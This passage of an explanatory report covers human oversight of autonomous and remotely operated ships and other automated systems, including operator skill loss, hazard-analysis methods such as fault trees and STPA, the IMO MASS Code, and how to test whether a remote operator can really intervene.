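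The dynamic positioning (DP) operators who tried the technology were generally positive about it, but they were reluctant to leave the bridge and preferred the idea of moving around within it. A captain in the study said he would never let a DP operator leave the bridge. Operators also did not want the software to do anything without telling them, and they wanted to be able to ask why it had made a prediction.

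Their caution seems justified. A 15-minute warning of worsening weather leaves plenty of time to walk back from a desk at the other end of the bridge, but a drive-off comes without such a warning. The system would be most useful for slow changes, and the operator would still have to be close by for fast ones.

The operators added that they might accept fewer notifications once they trusted the system more. People normally adjust to a reliable machine this way, but this is also how automation bias starts. One of Degrell's interviewees said that people relax as they get comfortable with a system, then pay more attention for a short time after an incident, until they have "repressed it". A trial lasting days or weeks would capture only the cautious early stage.

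### Losing skill, and never getting it

Degrell's interviewees worried that they would get worse at handling a vessel if they only monitored it. One thought operators would need continuous training, for example by doing part of each operation by hand, as Bainbridge recommended. Another asked how much manual practice an operator would get in a year if everything went as planned 99.99 per cent of the time. An operator who worked 12-hour watches for half the year would get about 13 minutes.

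The trade magazine Offshore Engineer (2022) made much the same complaint about ordinary DP, saying it had become so reliable that many operators were unprepared for faults. The interviews about critical incidents showed that some operators do prepare mentally.

The evidence here comes from what people said about skill loss, which none of these studies measured. Experienced people may overestimate how good they used to be. Measuring the loss would require testing the same operators on manual handling every year for several years, and comparing those who use more automation with those who use less.

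People may also never learn how a tool works in the first place. Saghafian and colleagues surveyed 69 Swedish maritime pilots, who carry portable units that predict a ship's course in narrow waters. The pilots used the prediction often and valued it, but many had no formal training and had taught themselves. They had difficulty detecting sensor errors and understanding how the system worked. Younger or less experienced pilots trusted it more, so those who relied on it most probably had the least experience to check it against. This is stronger evidence than the worries about future ships, because it concerns a tool that pilots already use.

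The ferry study found a similar gap ashore, where experts said the lack of training standards and certificates for remote operators was a major barrier. Remote operators must understand electrical and digital systems and be able to switch between ships, and neither is a large part of what officers learn at sea.

### Trust on drilling rigs

Trust in colleagues can be as risky as trust in a machine. In *Effects of trust in high-risk organizations during technological changes* (2015), Gunhild Sætren and Karin Laumann studied the introduction of automated drilling equipment in the Norwegian petroleum industry and found that trust delayed the discovery of problems. This could happen if a drilling crew believed that the supplier had tested the equipment, and the supplier believed that the crew would report anything odd, so each had less reason to check carefully.

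The coordinator of the project that moved the chief engineer ashore told WorkBoat365 that the real work was "changing mindsets, procedures, and how sea and shore teams trust each other". Teams that distrust each other will communicate badly, but trust can also cause problems. Both teams may miss a leak if the shore engineer trusts the crew to notice it and the crew trust him to see it on his screen. The Norwegian regulator's insistence on reports and risk assessments is useful partly because it does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

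### People, fish and nets

Safety is often the argument for moving operators ashore, and the move does protect the operators themselves from the dangers of working at sea. An engineer in Horten does not risk falling overboard, and the subsea team in Haugesund spent a shift in an office instead of up to two weeks at sea. Work ashore brings milder complaints, such as the long hours of sitting still and looking at screens that Man and Persson mention. Whether the move also makes the ship safer, or protects anyone still aboard or on a nearby vessel, is a separate question.

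A fish farm has at least three distinct risks, the first of which is to people. Feeding operators who work from an office make fewer boat trips and spend less time around cranes and on wet decks, so remote feeding should reduce injuries even if it doesn't improve the feeding.

The risk to the fish depends on what the operator can see. A camera covers only part of a pen, and software that recommends a ration from the picture is limited to the same view. In murky water, the operator may not be able to tell whether the fish have stopped eating or moved out of sight. Someone on the barge could also look at the surface and the neighbouring pens.

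The third risk is to the structure, mainly the net, because fish can escape through holes. Using a robot instead of a diver to inspect the net can reduce the risk to people, but it protects the net equally well only if the robot finds the holes the diver would have found. Rough weather makes this harder, since waves and currents move both the net and the robot. It can also keep boats away from the farm, so the operator ashore may see a problem and be unable to send anyone. Farms far out at sea have the most to gain from remote work, but they will also have the most days of rough weather.

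An injury rate alone can mislead. If a company moves its staff ashore and injuries fall by half, the automation may still be feeding the fish badly or missing holes in the net. Injuries to people, harm to fish and damage to structures therefore need separate figures.

### Small samples and imagined systems

Seven interviews can reveal a practice that nobody had thought to ask about, such as adjusting DP by hand in automatic mode, but not how common it is. Even if seven operators picked at random all agreed on something, a third of all operators might still disagree. Degrell's seven all worked for one company, whose procedures and clients will have shaped their answers, so they were not a random sample. She had been part of the working environment on the vessel where she observed the four operators. That probably made them more open with her, and she acknowledges that it may have affected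 the study in ways she could not determine.

Published accounts of working centres mostly quote company managers and staff whom the company is happy to have quoted. Vestly may well enjoy his comfortable chair and better coffee, but an operator who found the work unbearable would be less likely to appear in the trade press. DP operators had the opposite interest, because they were judging systems that might replace them.

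Many of the opinions also concern systems that do not exist yet. Degrell asked the operators to disregard technical, economic and legal obstacles, so each was free to imagine a different system, from software that often fails in bad weather to a nearly perfect machine. Man and Persson likewise say that some of their findings reflect what people expect of remote centres more than settled practice. People who work with a system every day are a good source on what it does now, but their forecasts about its successor deserve less weight.

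Some of the missing evidence could be collected fairly cheaply on the three Norwegian cargo ships while there are still people on board. Somebody could record every problem on each ship, who noticed it first, and how long it took the engineer ashore to notice it as well. If the crew keep finding problems that the engineer ashore learns about only from them, the owners and the regulator should know that before the navigator leaves the ship.

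## Predicting failures of oversight before a system is in service

Before the first ship sails without a crew, the owner of a new remote operation centre needs to know how its operators might fail. There are no accident data for such a centre yet, and experience with today's ships may not apply. Analysts therefore work out what could go wrong from a description of the planned system.

The methods are easiest to compare on a single task. Suppose a remote operator supervises three uncrewed ships. One is crossing a busy strait when its software finds no safe way past two approaching vessels and sounds a collision warning. The operator has to notice the warning, understand the traffic, take control and steer the ship clear.

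### Working backwards with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the accident and branches down into its possible causes. The causes under an AND gate must all occur together to produce the event above them, while any one cause under an OR gate is enough.

Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) wrote *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* at DNV GL (now DNV) for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). They drew a fault tree for three identical ships sailing between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn, with one bridge operator and one engine operator in a centre ashore. In the tree, a ship can fail to avoid a collision because of a failure to detect the other vessel, analyse the situation, plan a manoeuvre or carry it out, or because the centre can no longer supervise the ship.

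The collision warning belongs to the planning branch, which in simplified form is

no safe plan = software fails to plan AND (operator does not realise it OR operator realises it but cannot plan correctly).

A louder alarm makes the operator more likely to hear a warning at once, but it does not help them understand the traffic in time.

Analysts who know how likely each event is can multiply the probabilities under an AND gate if the events are independent, and add those under an OR gate if the probabilities are small. Øie and colleagues did not calculate any probabilities, because they had no valid data and did not think expert judgement would give reliable estimates. They also stopped dividing events where the smaller events became too closely correlated to treat as separate yes-or-no events. Their tree is therefore useful for showing what has to go wrong, but it doesn't show how much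 one failure raises the chance of another.

### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. Neurohr and colleagues summarise its four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls the ship, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause them. In the third step, they usually ask whether a command could do harm if the operator does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon.

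For an operator who should take control and turn the ship to starboard, the answers might look like this.

| How the command is unsafe | What happens | Feedback that may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | The ship sails on without a safe plan | A clear sign that the software has no plan |
| The operator gives it in the wrong situation | The ship turns towards a third vessel | A camera view of that side |
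| The operator gives it too late | The ship is too close to get clear | A sign that the video is several seconds old |
| The operator ends it too soon | The software steers back towards the danger | A preview of what the software will do next |

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) could have identified the problem on Big Orange XVIII, where the captain's steering commands had no effect because the autopilot was on. A fault tree that lists only broken components would have missed it, since the steering gear was working. STPA also suits remote operation because it includes the data link. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review in which STPA was the only method that researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between the ship and the control centre.

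The drawback is that STPA can produce a long list of unsafe commands without showing which of them are likely.

### Following the operator and the software side by side

*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, 2019) introduced concurrent task analysis for ship collisions. The method sets out the operator's tasks and the software's tasks in parallel. Analysts first draw the sequence of events and the points where it can branch. They then break each event into tasks until every task involves only gathering information, making a decision or acting. This three-part model originally described how nuclear power plant crews respond to accidents, according to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*. Analysts also mark the tasks that run all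 the time and those where the operator or the software needs data or a command from the other.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry built to cross a canal in Trondheim. In the paper's scenario, the ferry correctly stops for one boat, but stopping puts it on a collision course with a second. The designers leave encounters with two boats to the operator.

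| Operator's task | What the software must do | Possible error by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching the screens | Send data to the centre | Does not watch regularly |
| Detect the danger | | Misses the second boat |
| Notice the alarm | Send the alarm | Does not see or hear it in time |
| Press the takeover button | Change mode | Presses it too late |
| Assess the risk of collision | | Misjudges it |
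| Choose a way to avoid the boats | | Has no suitable plan |
| Steer with the joystick | Carry out the commands | Steers badly |

The middle column shows how a failure can spread from one side to the other. If the software does not send the alarm, the operator can respond only if they have detected the second boat unaided. If the software does not change mode, the operator cannot steer, even if they have done everything right up to then.

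Thieme (2020) calls the method success-oriented because analysts describe what has to go right and then turn each task into a possible error. They could therefore overlook actions that are not part of any task, such as putting a notepad down on a DP console. The number of errors identified also depends heavily on the scope and detail of the analysis. Cheng and colleagues list one earlier study of remotely operated ships that identified 22 human errors and another that identified 190.

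A list of predicted errors is useful if designers get it while changes such as moving a button are still easy. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) used a standard set of error types to predict 190 errors that could occur in a remote control centre during an environmental survey. She concludes that methods like this can improve a design before the system or its users exist.

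### What DNV GL found for ships with few or no crew

Øie and colleagues collected hazards for their fault tree of the three remotely operated ships at a two-day workshop with people from EMSA, the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the shipping industry. Their log had 50 entries, 45 of which went into the tree.

The main concern was a failure that the software does not recognise. If it misses a small boat, it raises no alarm, and the operator will see the boat only if they are looking at the right ship at the time. Even an alarm may not be enough, because the operator relies largely on the same data as the software. In one example, the radar picks up a weak echo in high seas and then loses it, and the operator has to search a large area of water with a camera.

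One of the most critical cases is when the software detects and correctly interprets the traffic, but the ship does not manoeuvre as ordered. The operator then has the most work and the least time. While they deal with that ship, the other two are partly or wholly unsupervised. Øie and colleagues also thought operators were far more likely to leave the desk for lunch or the toilet than because of a fire or an attack. The engine operator would then have to watch the bridge station as well, perhaps without knowing much about navigation.

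The other five entries in the log concern emergencies with nobody aboard. After a ship hits a kayak, for example, the operator may not realise that somebody is in the water and may not call for help.

The first part of *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020) covers ships with a small crew, a bridge that is sometimes empty, and no control centre ashore. Its cases are a domestic passenger ship, a short-sea container ship and an ocean-going bulk carrier. The crew carry a portable alarm and go to the bridge when it sounds.

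Many of the hazards are mundane. The battery may run out, the engine room may be too loud, or the operator may be inside a tank and unable to get out quickly. Some operators may decide not to go to the bridge because the ship has handled similar situations before. Those who get there may trust the automation too much to intervene, or trust it too little and override it when it is right.

The researchers also describe a slower accident. More sensors can produce more alarms, each seemingly minor, so the crew may acknowledge an alarm about a damaged cargo hatch without investigating it. The ship later meets a storm on a badly chosen route, water comes over the deck and into the hold, and the ship loses stability. No single alarm would have shown that the hatch and the route were dangerous together.

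Each part of the study groups its proposed measures under four aims.

| Small crew on board | Operators ashore |
|---|---|
| Reliable communication with other ships, including when the bridge is empty | Reliable navigation systems, with several independent types of sensor |
| Making sure the operator can get to the bridge | Clear displays, prioritised alarms and regular practice in manual control |
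| Preventing unfamiliar and complex tasks from impairing performance | Enough capacity, with limits on how many ships operators may steer by hand at once |
| Backup equipment and reliable systems | A minimum risk condition that every ship can enter |

A minimum risk condition is the safest state a ship can reach when it can't continue normally. One proposal is that a critical event on one ship should automatically put the operator's other ships into this state. The operator could then concentrate on the ship in trouble, but a ship with no fault might be stopped in a busy fairway. The safest state therefore has to depend on where each ship is.

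Some of the cheaper proposals, such as scheduling voyages so that several ships do not enter port at the same time, look sensible even without better data. Choosing between the expensive ones is harder, because Øie and colleagues did not rank the four aims or give probabilities. An owner cannot tell from the study whether another sensor or another operator would prevent more collisions.

### A shared database of hazards

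Analysing every new centre from scratch would repeat much of this work. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database in which analysts would store hazards in general form, with their causes, potential harms and possible countermeasures. A team seeking certification for a particular ship and centre would start from the relevant entries, such as those for taking over during a port entry, and add what it learned.

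The proposal sorts hazards by whether they come from the data link, the operator's screens and controls, or the operator. It adds a category for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A test for broken equipment would not find these hazards, which include text that is too small to read and a warning that does not make clear that the picture is out of date.

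Neurohr and colleagues also compared 15 methods that could supply the entries. Methods designed for human error mostly do not cover the data link, so the researchers suggest either a broad method such as STPA, with extensions, or a technical method combined with one for human factors. They used their own judgement to decide whether each method can cover a category, and did not rate how well.

The database is still a concept, so nobody knows how much time it would save. It could help small companies in particular, since they may never have seen a failure that others know well. But a hazard can change with the harbour, the ship or the number of operators, and a team that works through the existing entries may think it has finished when it has not. A good list was also not enough for the crews who ticked "Auto Pilot Off".

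### Giving human error a probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task. The petroleum industry has its own version, Petro-HRA, which analysts use mainly as part of a larger calculation of major accident risk, according to *The Petro-HRA Guideline* from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE). The developers adapted a method from nuclear power because its descriptions and values did not always suit offshore work.

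Analysts first break the task into steps and identify possible errors, their consequences and the chances of recovery. They then model how the errors combine and estimate their probability, as IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project* explains. The estimate starts from a nominal value, which analysts adjust for conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the displays. In simplified form,

error probability = nominal probability × factor for each condition.

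A factor above 1 raises the estimated probability of error, and a factor below 1 lowers it. Suppose, for example, that an operator would normally fail to deal with a collision warning 1 time in 100. If analysts multiply this by 5 because there is little time and by 2 because the display is confusing, the estimate rises to 10 failures in 100.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to justify. Most methods of this kind come from nuclear power and other process industries, and Cheng and colleagues describe data on autonomous ships as extremely scarce. Analysts have mostly relied instead on expert judgement, which Øie and colleagues considered too unreliable.

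Cheng and colleagues used measurements from the 32 gamers and navigators in Veitch's simulator experiment to try to improve on methods that multiply fixed factors. Their model, a Bayesian network, can give each combination of conditions its own probability. This is more realistic when conditions make each other worse, but it requires data for every combination.

The data on whether people took over in time covered eight combinations, with about four people in each. Everybody succeeded in some combinations and nobody did in one, so the model contains failure probabilities of 0 and 1. But even when all four people succeeded, the true failure rate could be about 50 per cent. The figures also seem inconsistent, because four people per combination would imply 6 collisions before takeover, whereas the paper reports 10.

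The experiment also left out two of the errors in the task analysis. The researchers made sure that participants watched the screens and could see and hear the takeover request, so they did not measure how often an operator fails to do either. On a quiet night shift, these may be the most common errors. The model can help show which conditions to investigate, but an owner should not copy its probabilities into a safety case.

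### Why the operator is not an independent barrier

Even an accurate error probability can give the wrong accident rate if analysts combine it carelessly with the automation's failure rate. In an invented example, a ship has 100 demanding encounters a year, and its automation fails in 1 of every 1,000. The operator recovers 90 per cent of these failures, and the rest end in accidents.

accidents a year = encounters × chance that the automation fails × chance that the operator then fails
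= 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01

That is one accident every 100 years on average. The calculation assumes that the operator recovers from automation failures in service as often as in whatever tests produced the 90 per cent figure. Suppose that the automation fails because fog hides a boat from the camera, and that the operator, who sees the same camera picture, recovers from only half of these failures.

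100 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05

The ship now has an accident every 20 years instead of every 100, although the automation is as reliable and the operator as competent as before. The operator is not an independent barrier, because the same cause that makes the automation fail also makes the operator more likely to miss the failure. A simulator test in which the operator takes over after an obvious engine failure is therefore a poor guide to how the same operator will perform in fog.

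This dependence can also make better automation less valuable than it looks. Suppose an upgrade makes failures ten times rarer by eliminating the obvious ones, which the operator nearly always caught. The remaining failures also mislead the operator, so recovery falls from 90 to 50 per cent. The accident rate then falls only by half, from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, instead of to a tenth of its old level.

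The calculation also leaves out accidents that the operator causes. If the operator wrongly overrides the automation in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and a tenth of these overrides end in a collision, that adds 0.01 accidents a year, which would double the total in the original example.

To estimate recovery properly, researchers would have to test operators on failures that the automation can't handle, giving them only the information they would have at the time. Designers can also make the operator less dependent on the automation. In the fog example, a source of information that restored recovery to 90 per cent would prevent as many accidents as making the automation five times more reliable. Such a source need not be expensive. Øie and colleagues suggest that operators call on the radio to check for other vessels when the sensors are degraded. A cargo ship would probably answer, but a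 kayaker may not have a radio.

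## Rules and assurance: what must be shown about human oversight

The maritime authority of the country where a cargo ship is registered (the flag state) is mainly responsible for deciding whether the evidence about the ship and its operators is good enough to let it sail. Since 1 July 2026, these authorities have had an international text to work from, the MASS Code, which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text. The Code is voluntary, and its general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

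### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which generally means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes high-speed craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. IMO has put off deciding on passenger ships until it has more experience, according to *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026). Most of the vessels described so far are therefore outside the Code's formal scope. The research craft on Lake Erie belonged to the US government, the ferries carry passengers, and Yara Birkeland and the two ASKO ships sail between Norwegian ports.

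Morgan also reports that the Code covers IMO's four degrees of autonomy. The Code's definitions and its provisions on modes of operation are based on whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether there are people on board, not on that scale. For every mode, the owner has to describe who or what controls each function, who supervises it, and from where. A ship might navigate autonomously in open water under supervision from shore, and switch to remote control near a port. Describing each mode is more useful than calling the whole ship "degree three", because the description identifies who should be watching the radar at each stage of the voyage.

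The owner must also define the ship's operational envelope, the conditions in which it can operate safely. These can include traffic as well as wind and waves. For example, the Code mentions a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state, much like the minimum risk condition in the EMSA study.

### A master who may be ashore

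Every ship under the Code should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode and has the means to intervene. The master may work on board or in a remote operation centre. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. The next master needs enough time to gain situation awareness before taking over. These provisions do not prevent one master from being responsible for several ships at once.

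If there is anybody on board, the master should be on board too. The owners of the Norwegian cargo ships plan to move the captain ashore last, which fits this rule as long as the rest of the crew leave at the same time or earlier. Under another chapter, however, a ship is expected to accommodate people it has picked up from the sea and let them talk to the remote operation centre. Read literally, the rule would mean that an uncrewed ship needed a master on board as soon as it had rescued someone, which IMO presumably didn't intend.

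Morgan calls the master's ability to intervene "a hard condition, not a general aspiration". The text is less strict than that. It is voluntary, and it does not specify how quickly the master must be able to act or how often intervention must succeed, so an owner could comply on paper by giving the master a joystick and a telephone number.

### What operators must be able to do

Operators on board and ashore should be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it. Under the Code, they should "always" be able and prepared to take over, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so.

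It does not define "ample time". The 90 seconds in the earlier head-on example would be ample for an operator already watching but too little for one who had to come from another room. An owner could define the phrase by comparing each operator's maximum response time with each system's response deadline, as the AUTOSHIP project proposed.

"Always" is harder to reconcile with plans for one operator to supervise several ships, because an operator who is steering one ship out of danger is not prepared to take over another. The Code allows an operator to delegate the alerts for selected ships to another desk, but this solves the problem only if someone at that desk has time to handle them.

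The provisions on controls are more precise, and several of them address problems that appeared in the accidents:

- An override should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate. On Big Orange XVIII, the handles did not override the autopilot.
- Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show which one it is. On the Jack Edwards, the chief mate held a lever that no longer controlled the rudder.
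- Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences. That would have helped the DP operator who could see only one line of alarms.

A system that is critical to the ship should also raise an alert when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, or is about to. This helps if the system can detect this. Software can compare the measured wind with a limit, but when a camera cannot pick out a kayak against a low sun, the system may have no measurement that reveals the problem.

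Remote operators should hold qualifications at least equal to those in STCW, IMO's convention on training seafarers, and have extra training in remote operation. The requirement is cautious, and the experiment with gamers and navigators was far too small to justify dropping it. However, an authority may count work in a remote operation centre as sea service when it renews an operator's certificate. An operator could therefore stay qualified for many years without going to sea, so Porathe's question about fading experience remains open.

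The Code also covers fatigue and boredom, but only in general terms. Staffing levels should allow for fatigue, and watch duties should keep operators attentive. The owner has to work out how to achieve this and how to prove it.

### Risk assessment and approval

The owner starts the approval process with a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its modes and its operational envelope. A risk assessment follows, and the Code mentions STPA and EMSA's method among the possible tools. The owner also submits a summary of how people and software divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. This summary must be detailed enough for the authority to judge the operators' workload. A test plan comes next, followed by the tests and final approval.

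The most useful provision on risk concerns failures with a common cause. The assessment should cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and the protective layers should mainly be independent of each other. Fog is one such event. If the operator and the software rely on the same camera, an owner who counts the operator as a separate layer has not met this provision. The Code also expects the owner to verify that every protective measure in the assessment works. An authority could reasonably apply this to people and ask for test results on the operators as well as on the radar.

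How much risk is acceptable remains open. The Code defines an intolerable risk as one that is "neither … negligible nor tolerable", which does not help to identify one. The owner and the authority agree on the criteria case by case, so two flag states could reach different conclusions about the same ship. Comparison with conventional ships is not much more reliable, because nobody has good figures for how often their crews recover from errors.

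Remote operators should take part in validation in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificate. Simulation can support full-scale testing of the data link and the controls but should not replace it, because they may work differently on the real ship. The operators' response to an emergency should be tested mainly in a simulator, since nobody can safely stage 30 near-collisions between large ships at sea and only a simulator can provide enough cases.

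Ships and centres need separate certificates, and a centre needs one for each ship it operates, so taking on another ship requires another survey. But the approval of the ship it already had may have been based on an operator with nothing else to watch. The Code gives this example but states only that it "may be necessary" to review the earlier assumptions. The review should be automatic, because both experiments comparing numbers of vessels found problems with three.

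### The timetable to 2032

IMO plans to replace the voluntary Code with a binding one. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives the main dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | IMO adopts the voluntary Code |
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | Work starts on a framework for collecting experience |
| 2028 | IMO develops the binding Code |
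| By 1 July 2030 | IMO expects to adopt the binding Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The binding Code enters into force |

The date on which the binding Code takes effect could still change, because IMO's road map includes a check on whether the Code is mature enough. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), the committee meets in mid-December, so as of early December 2026 there is no outcome yet.

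The most important decision about the trial period may be what data to collect. The road map provides for a common template and repository, four summary reports and a comprehensive report. If the template covers only accidents and serious failures, IMO's data in 2030 will have the same gaps as the DP database. The template should at least include hours of supervised operation, the number of ships per operator, every takeover and handover, and how much time was left when the operator acted.

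Much of this information should exist. The Code calls for logs that can reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote commands and the software's decisions, and for owners to keep them for at least 30 days. That is long enough after a collision, when investigators arrive quickly, but too short to compare a year of routine takeovers unless the centre extracts the takeover records before deleting the logs.

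### DNV's guidance

Classification societies turn general goals like these into technical criteria. DNV's class guideline *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, first published in 2018, grades each navigation function by how the operator and the software share it. The operator may do everything, with or without advice from the software. The software may also act only after the operator agrees, act unless the operator overrides it, or act alone.

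The difference between agreeing and overriding matters most when the operator does nothing. If the software must wait for agreement, an operator who has fallen asleep blocks the manoeuvre, and the ship may hit something that the software would have avoided. If the software acts unless overridden, nobody stops a bad plan while the operator sleeps. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often the software is wrong and whether failing to manoeuvre is dangerous in the waters where the ship operates. The guideline also covers the remote control centre and the communication link, and says the ship should have minimum risk conditions to fall back on.

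Under DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), an owner states a claim about the system, explains why it should be true, and supplies evidence for each step. The practice treats people and procedures as part of the system, and assurance continues after the system enters service because the software and its surroundings change. This approach makes gaps easier to see. It doesn't set how well operators must perform, so an owner can still present a well-structured argument for a very weak claim.

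### Petroleum rules and CRIOP

Norway's petroleum regulations are binding and in some ways stricter. The *Management Regulations* require companies that need more than one safety barrier to make the barriers sufficiently independent. Companies must set performance requirements for the technical, operational and organisational parts of each barrier, and their staff must know which parts are not working. An operator's response is an operational part, so a company that relies on it should be able to state what the operator must achieve. The *Facilities Regulations* require control systems to give alarms that people can perceive and process in the time that safe operation requires. This requirement is close to the comparison of response time and deadline.

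CRIOP is a method for checking whether a control room meets such demands. The name comes from "crisis intervention and operability", and SINTEF publishes the handbook. One part of the method has checklists on topics such as layout, alarms, procedures and training. In the other, a group that includes experienced operators works through an accident scenario and asks, for each event, whether the operator could notice what is happening, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out.

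Suppose a group examines the case of the drifting position sensor on the vessel beside the platform. They might find that the operator can detect the drift only by looking out of a window, and that the operator's chair faces the other way. This analysis takes a few days of people's time, and the company can do it before the control room is built.

CRIOP's weakness is that it relies on the group's opinions instead of measurements. The group may wrongly agree that an operator would notice an alarm within 30 seconds. Experienced operators may also judge a new control room by the habits they learned in the old one. A company could use CRIOP to find the doubtful steps and then test them in a simulator.

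### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

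Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual in a law, but it only requires suppliers to enable people to remain aware of it. An operator can know about the bias and still trust a screen that shows no alarms. The required stop function also suits a feeding system better than a ship in a narrow channel.

The Act covers only part of this field. Its list of high-risk uses does not mention shipping or fish farming, but it includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. A system that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably count, but an assistant that suggests cheaper switching plans for the next day might not, unless operators rely on it to protect the grid.

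Article 14 does not apply directly to ship equipment, which falls under a separate EU directive on marine equipment. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it sets technical standards under that directive. An automatic navigation system may therefore eventually face a similar duty under the directive.

In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including energy supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

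### Oversight or blame

All these texts call for real human oversight, but a supervisor with a title and a screen may have very little influence over what happens. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a practical way to tell real oversight from nominal oversight. They argue that people and machines can work together well only if each is observable, predictable and directable by the other. A navigator, for example, must be able to see what the automation is doing, tell what it will do next, and change what it does.

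Big Orange XVIII lacked all three properties. The captain did not realise that the autopilot was on, expected full power to slow the vessel, and could not steer with the handles. Even a system with these properties is little use to an operator who has no time or attention to spare.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system may take the blame for an accident even if the operator had little control over what went wrong. The blame then shifts away from the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A master ashore would be an obvious candidate for this blame, because the master is responsible at all times and investigators can easily find a moment when he could have pressed the override button.

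There is still a good case for naming one responsible person. If a supplier wrote the software, an owner bought it and a third company runs the centre, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. A master with real authority can also refuse to sail in fog, which a committee is unlikely to do in the middle of the night. Under the Code, companies that develop or operate the software should also be accountable for its performance, and the software should be traceable to them, so responsibility does not fall entirely on the master.

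If the master could not have prevented an accident, he was not a safeguard, and blaming him makes him a scapegoat. Investigators could test this after a collision by putting ten other qualified operators through the same events in a simulator, with the same screens, workload and time. If eight of them also hit the other ship, the owner should not be able to blame the master. It would be much better to run such tests before an accident happens.

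### An argument for one claim

Suppose an owner with three cargo ships and one remote operator claims that the operator will prevent a collision when the automation cannot. This claim is too vague to test because it gives no success rate. Now suppose the owner's risk assessment assumes that the operator will prevent 90 per cent of these collisions in specified waters and weather.

The owner also needs separate evidence for handovers and takeovers, since operators who respond well to alarms may do badly without one.

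The table divides the claim into six parts. Its time limits come from the head-on example, and the other figures are also illustrative.

| Part | Test | Pass criterion | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Late in a normal watch, a boat that the software has missed appears on camera | Operator notices within 30 seconds | Operators often notice late, or no screen shows the boat |
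| Understanding | The software proposes a bad plan among many good ones | Operator rejects it and can explain the danger | Operators often accept bad plans, or reject good and bad alike |
| Time | The danger begins while the operator is doing another routine task | Operator orders the right turn within 90 seconds | Orders often come too late |
| Authority | An unannounced drill in which the captain cannot be reached | Operator turns the ship without asking, and nobody gives a conflicting command | Operator needs permission or waits for it |
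| Working controls | Override from every desk and in every mode, on the real ship and with the worst permitted data link | The ship begins to respond within 2 seconds every time | One command has no effect |
| Workload | Two ships need help at once | Both stay clear, through the operator, a colleague or a safe fallback | One ship often runs out of time |

A single bad result is enough to show that authority or working controls are inadequate. If one of ten modes disconnects the joystick, the controls fail even though the other nine modes work. The other parts of oversight vary between people and occasions, so the owner has to count how often each one succeeds or fails.

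Testing each part separately and adding up the passes is inefficient and unconvincing. If all six parts have to succeed and are independent, each must succeed about 98.3 per cent of the time for the whole intervention to succeed 90 per cent of the time. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, the owner would need about 170 trials of each part without a failure. If the owner tested complete interventions instead, from the first sign of danger to the ship passing clear, about 30 trials without a failure would be enough.

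With 30 complete interventions of one kind, the results fall into three ranges:

| Failures in 30 trials | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is good evidence that operators succeed at least 90 per cent of the time |
| 1 to 6 | The trials do not settle it |
| 7 or more | There is good evidence that operators succeed less than 90 per cent of the time |

The middle range is wide, and owners should not treat a result in it as a pass, however tempting. Operators who fail a fifth of the time could easily produce three failures in 30, even though that is an observed success rate of exactly 90 per cent. With one failure, the owner could continue to 46 trials, provided the plan allowed for this from the start, and count the result as a pass if there were no more failures. Otherwise the owner should not rely on the operator to succeed 90 per cent of the time. Recording how each part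 went in every trial shows what to fix.

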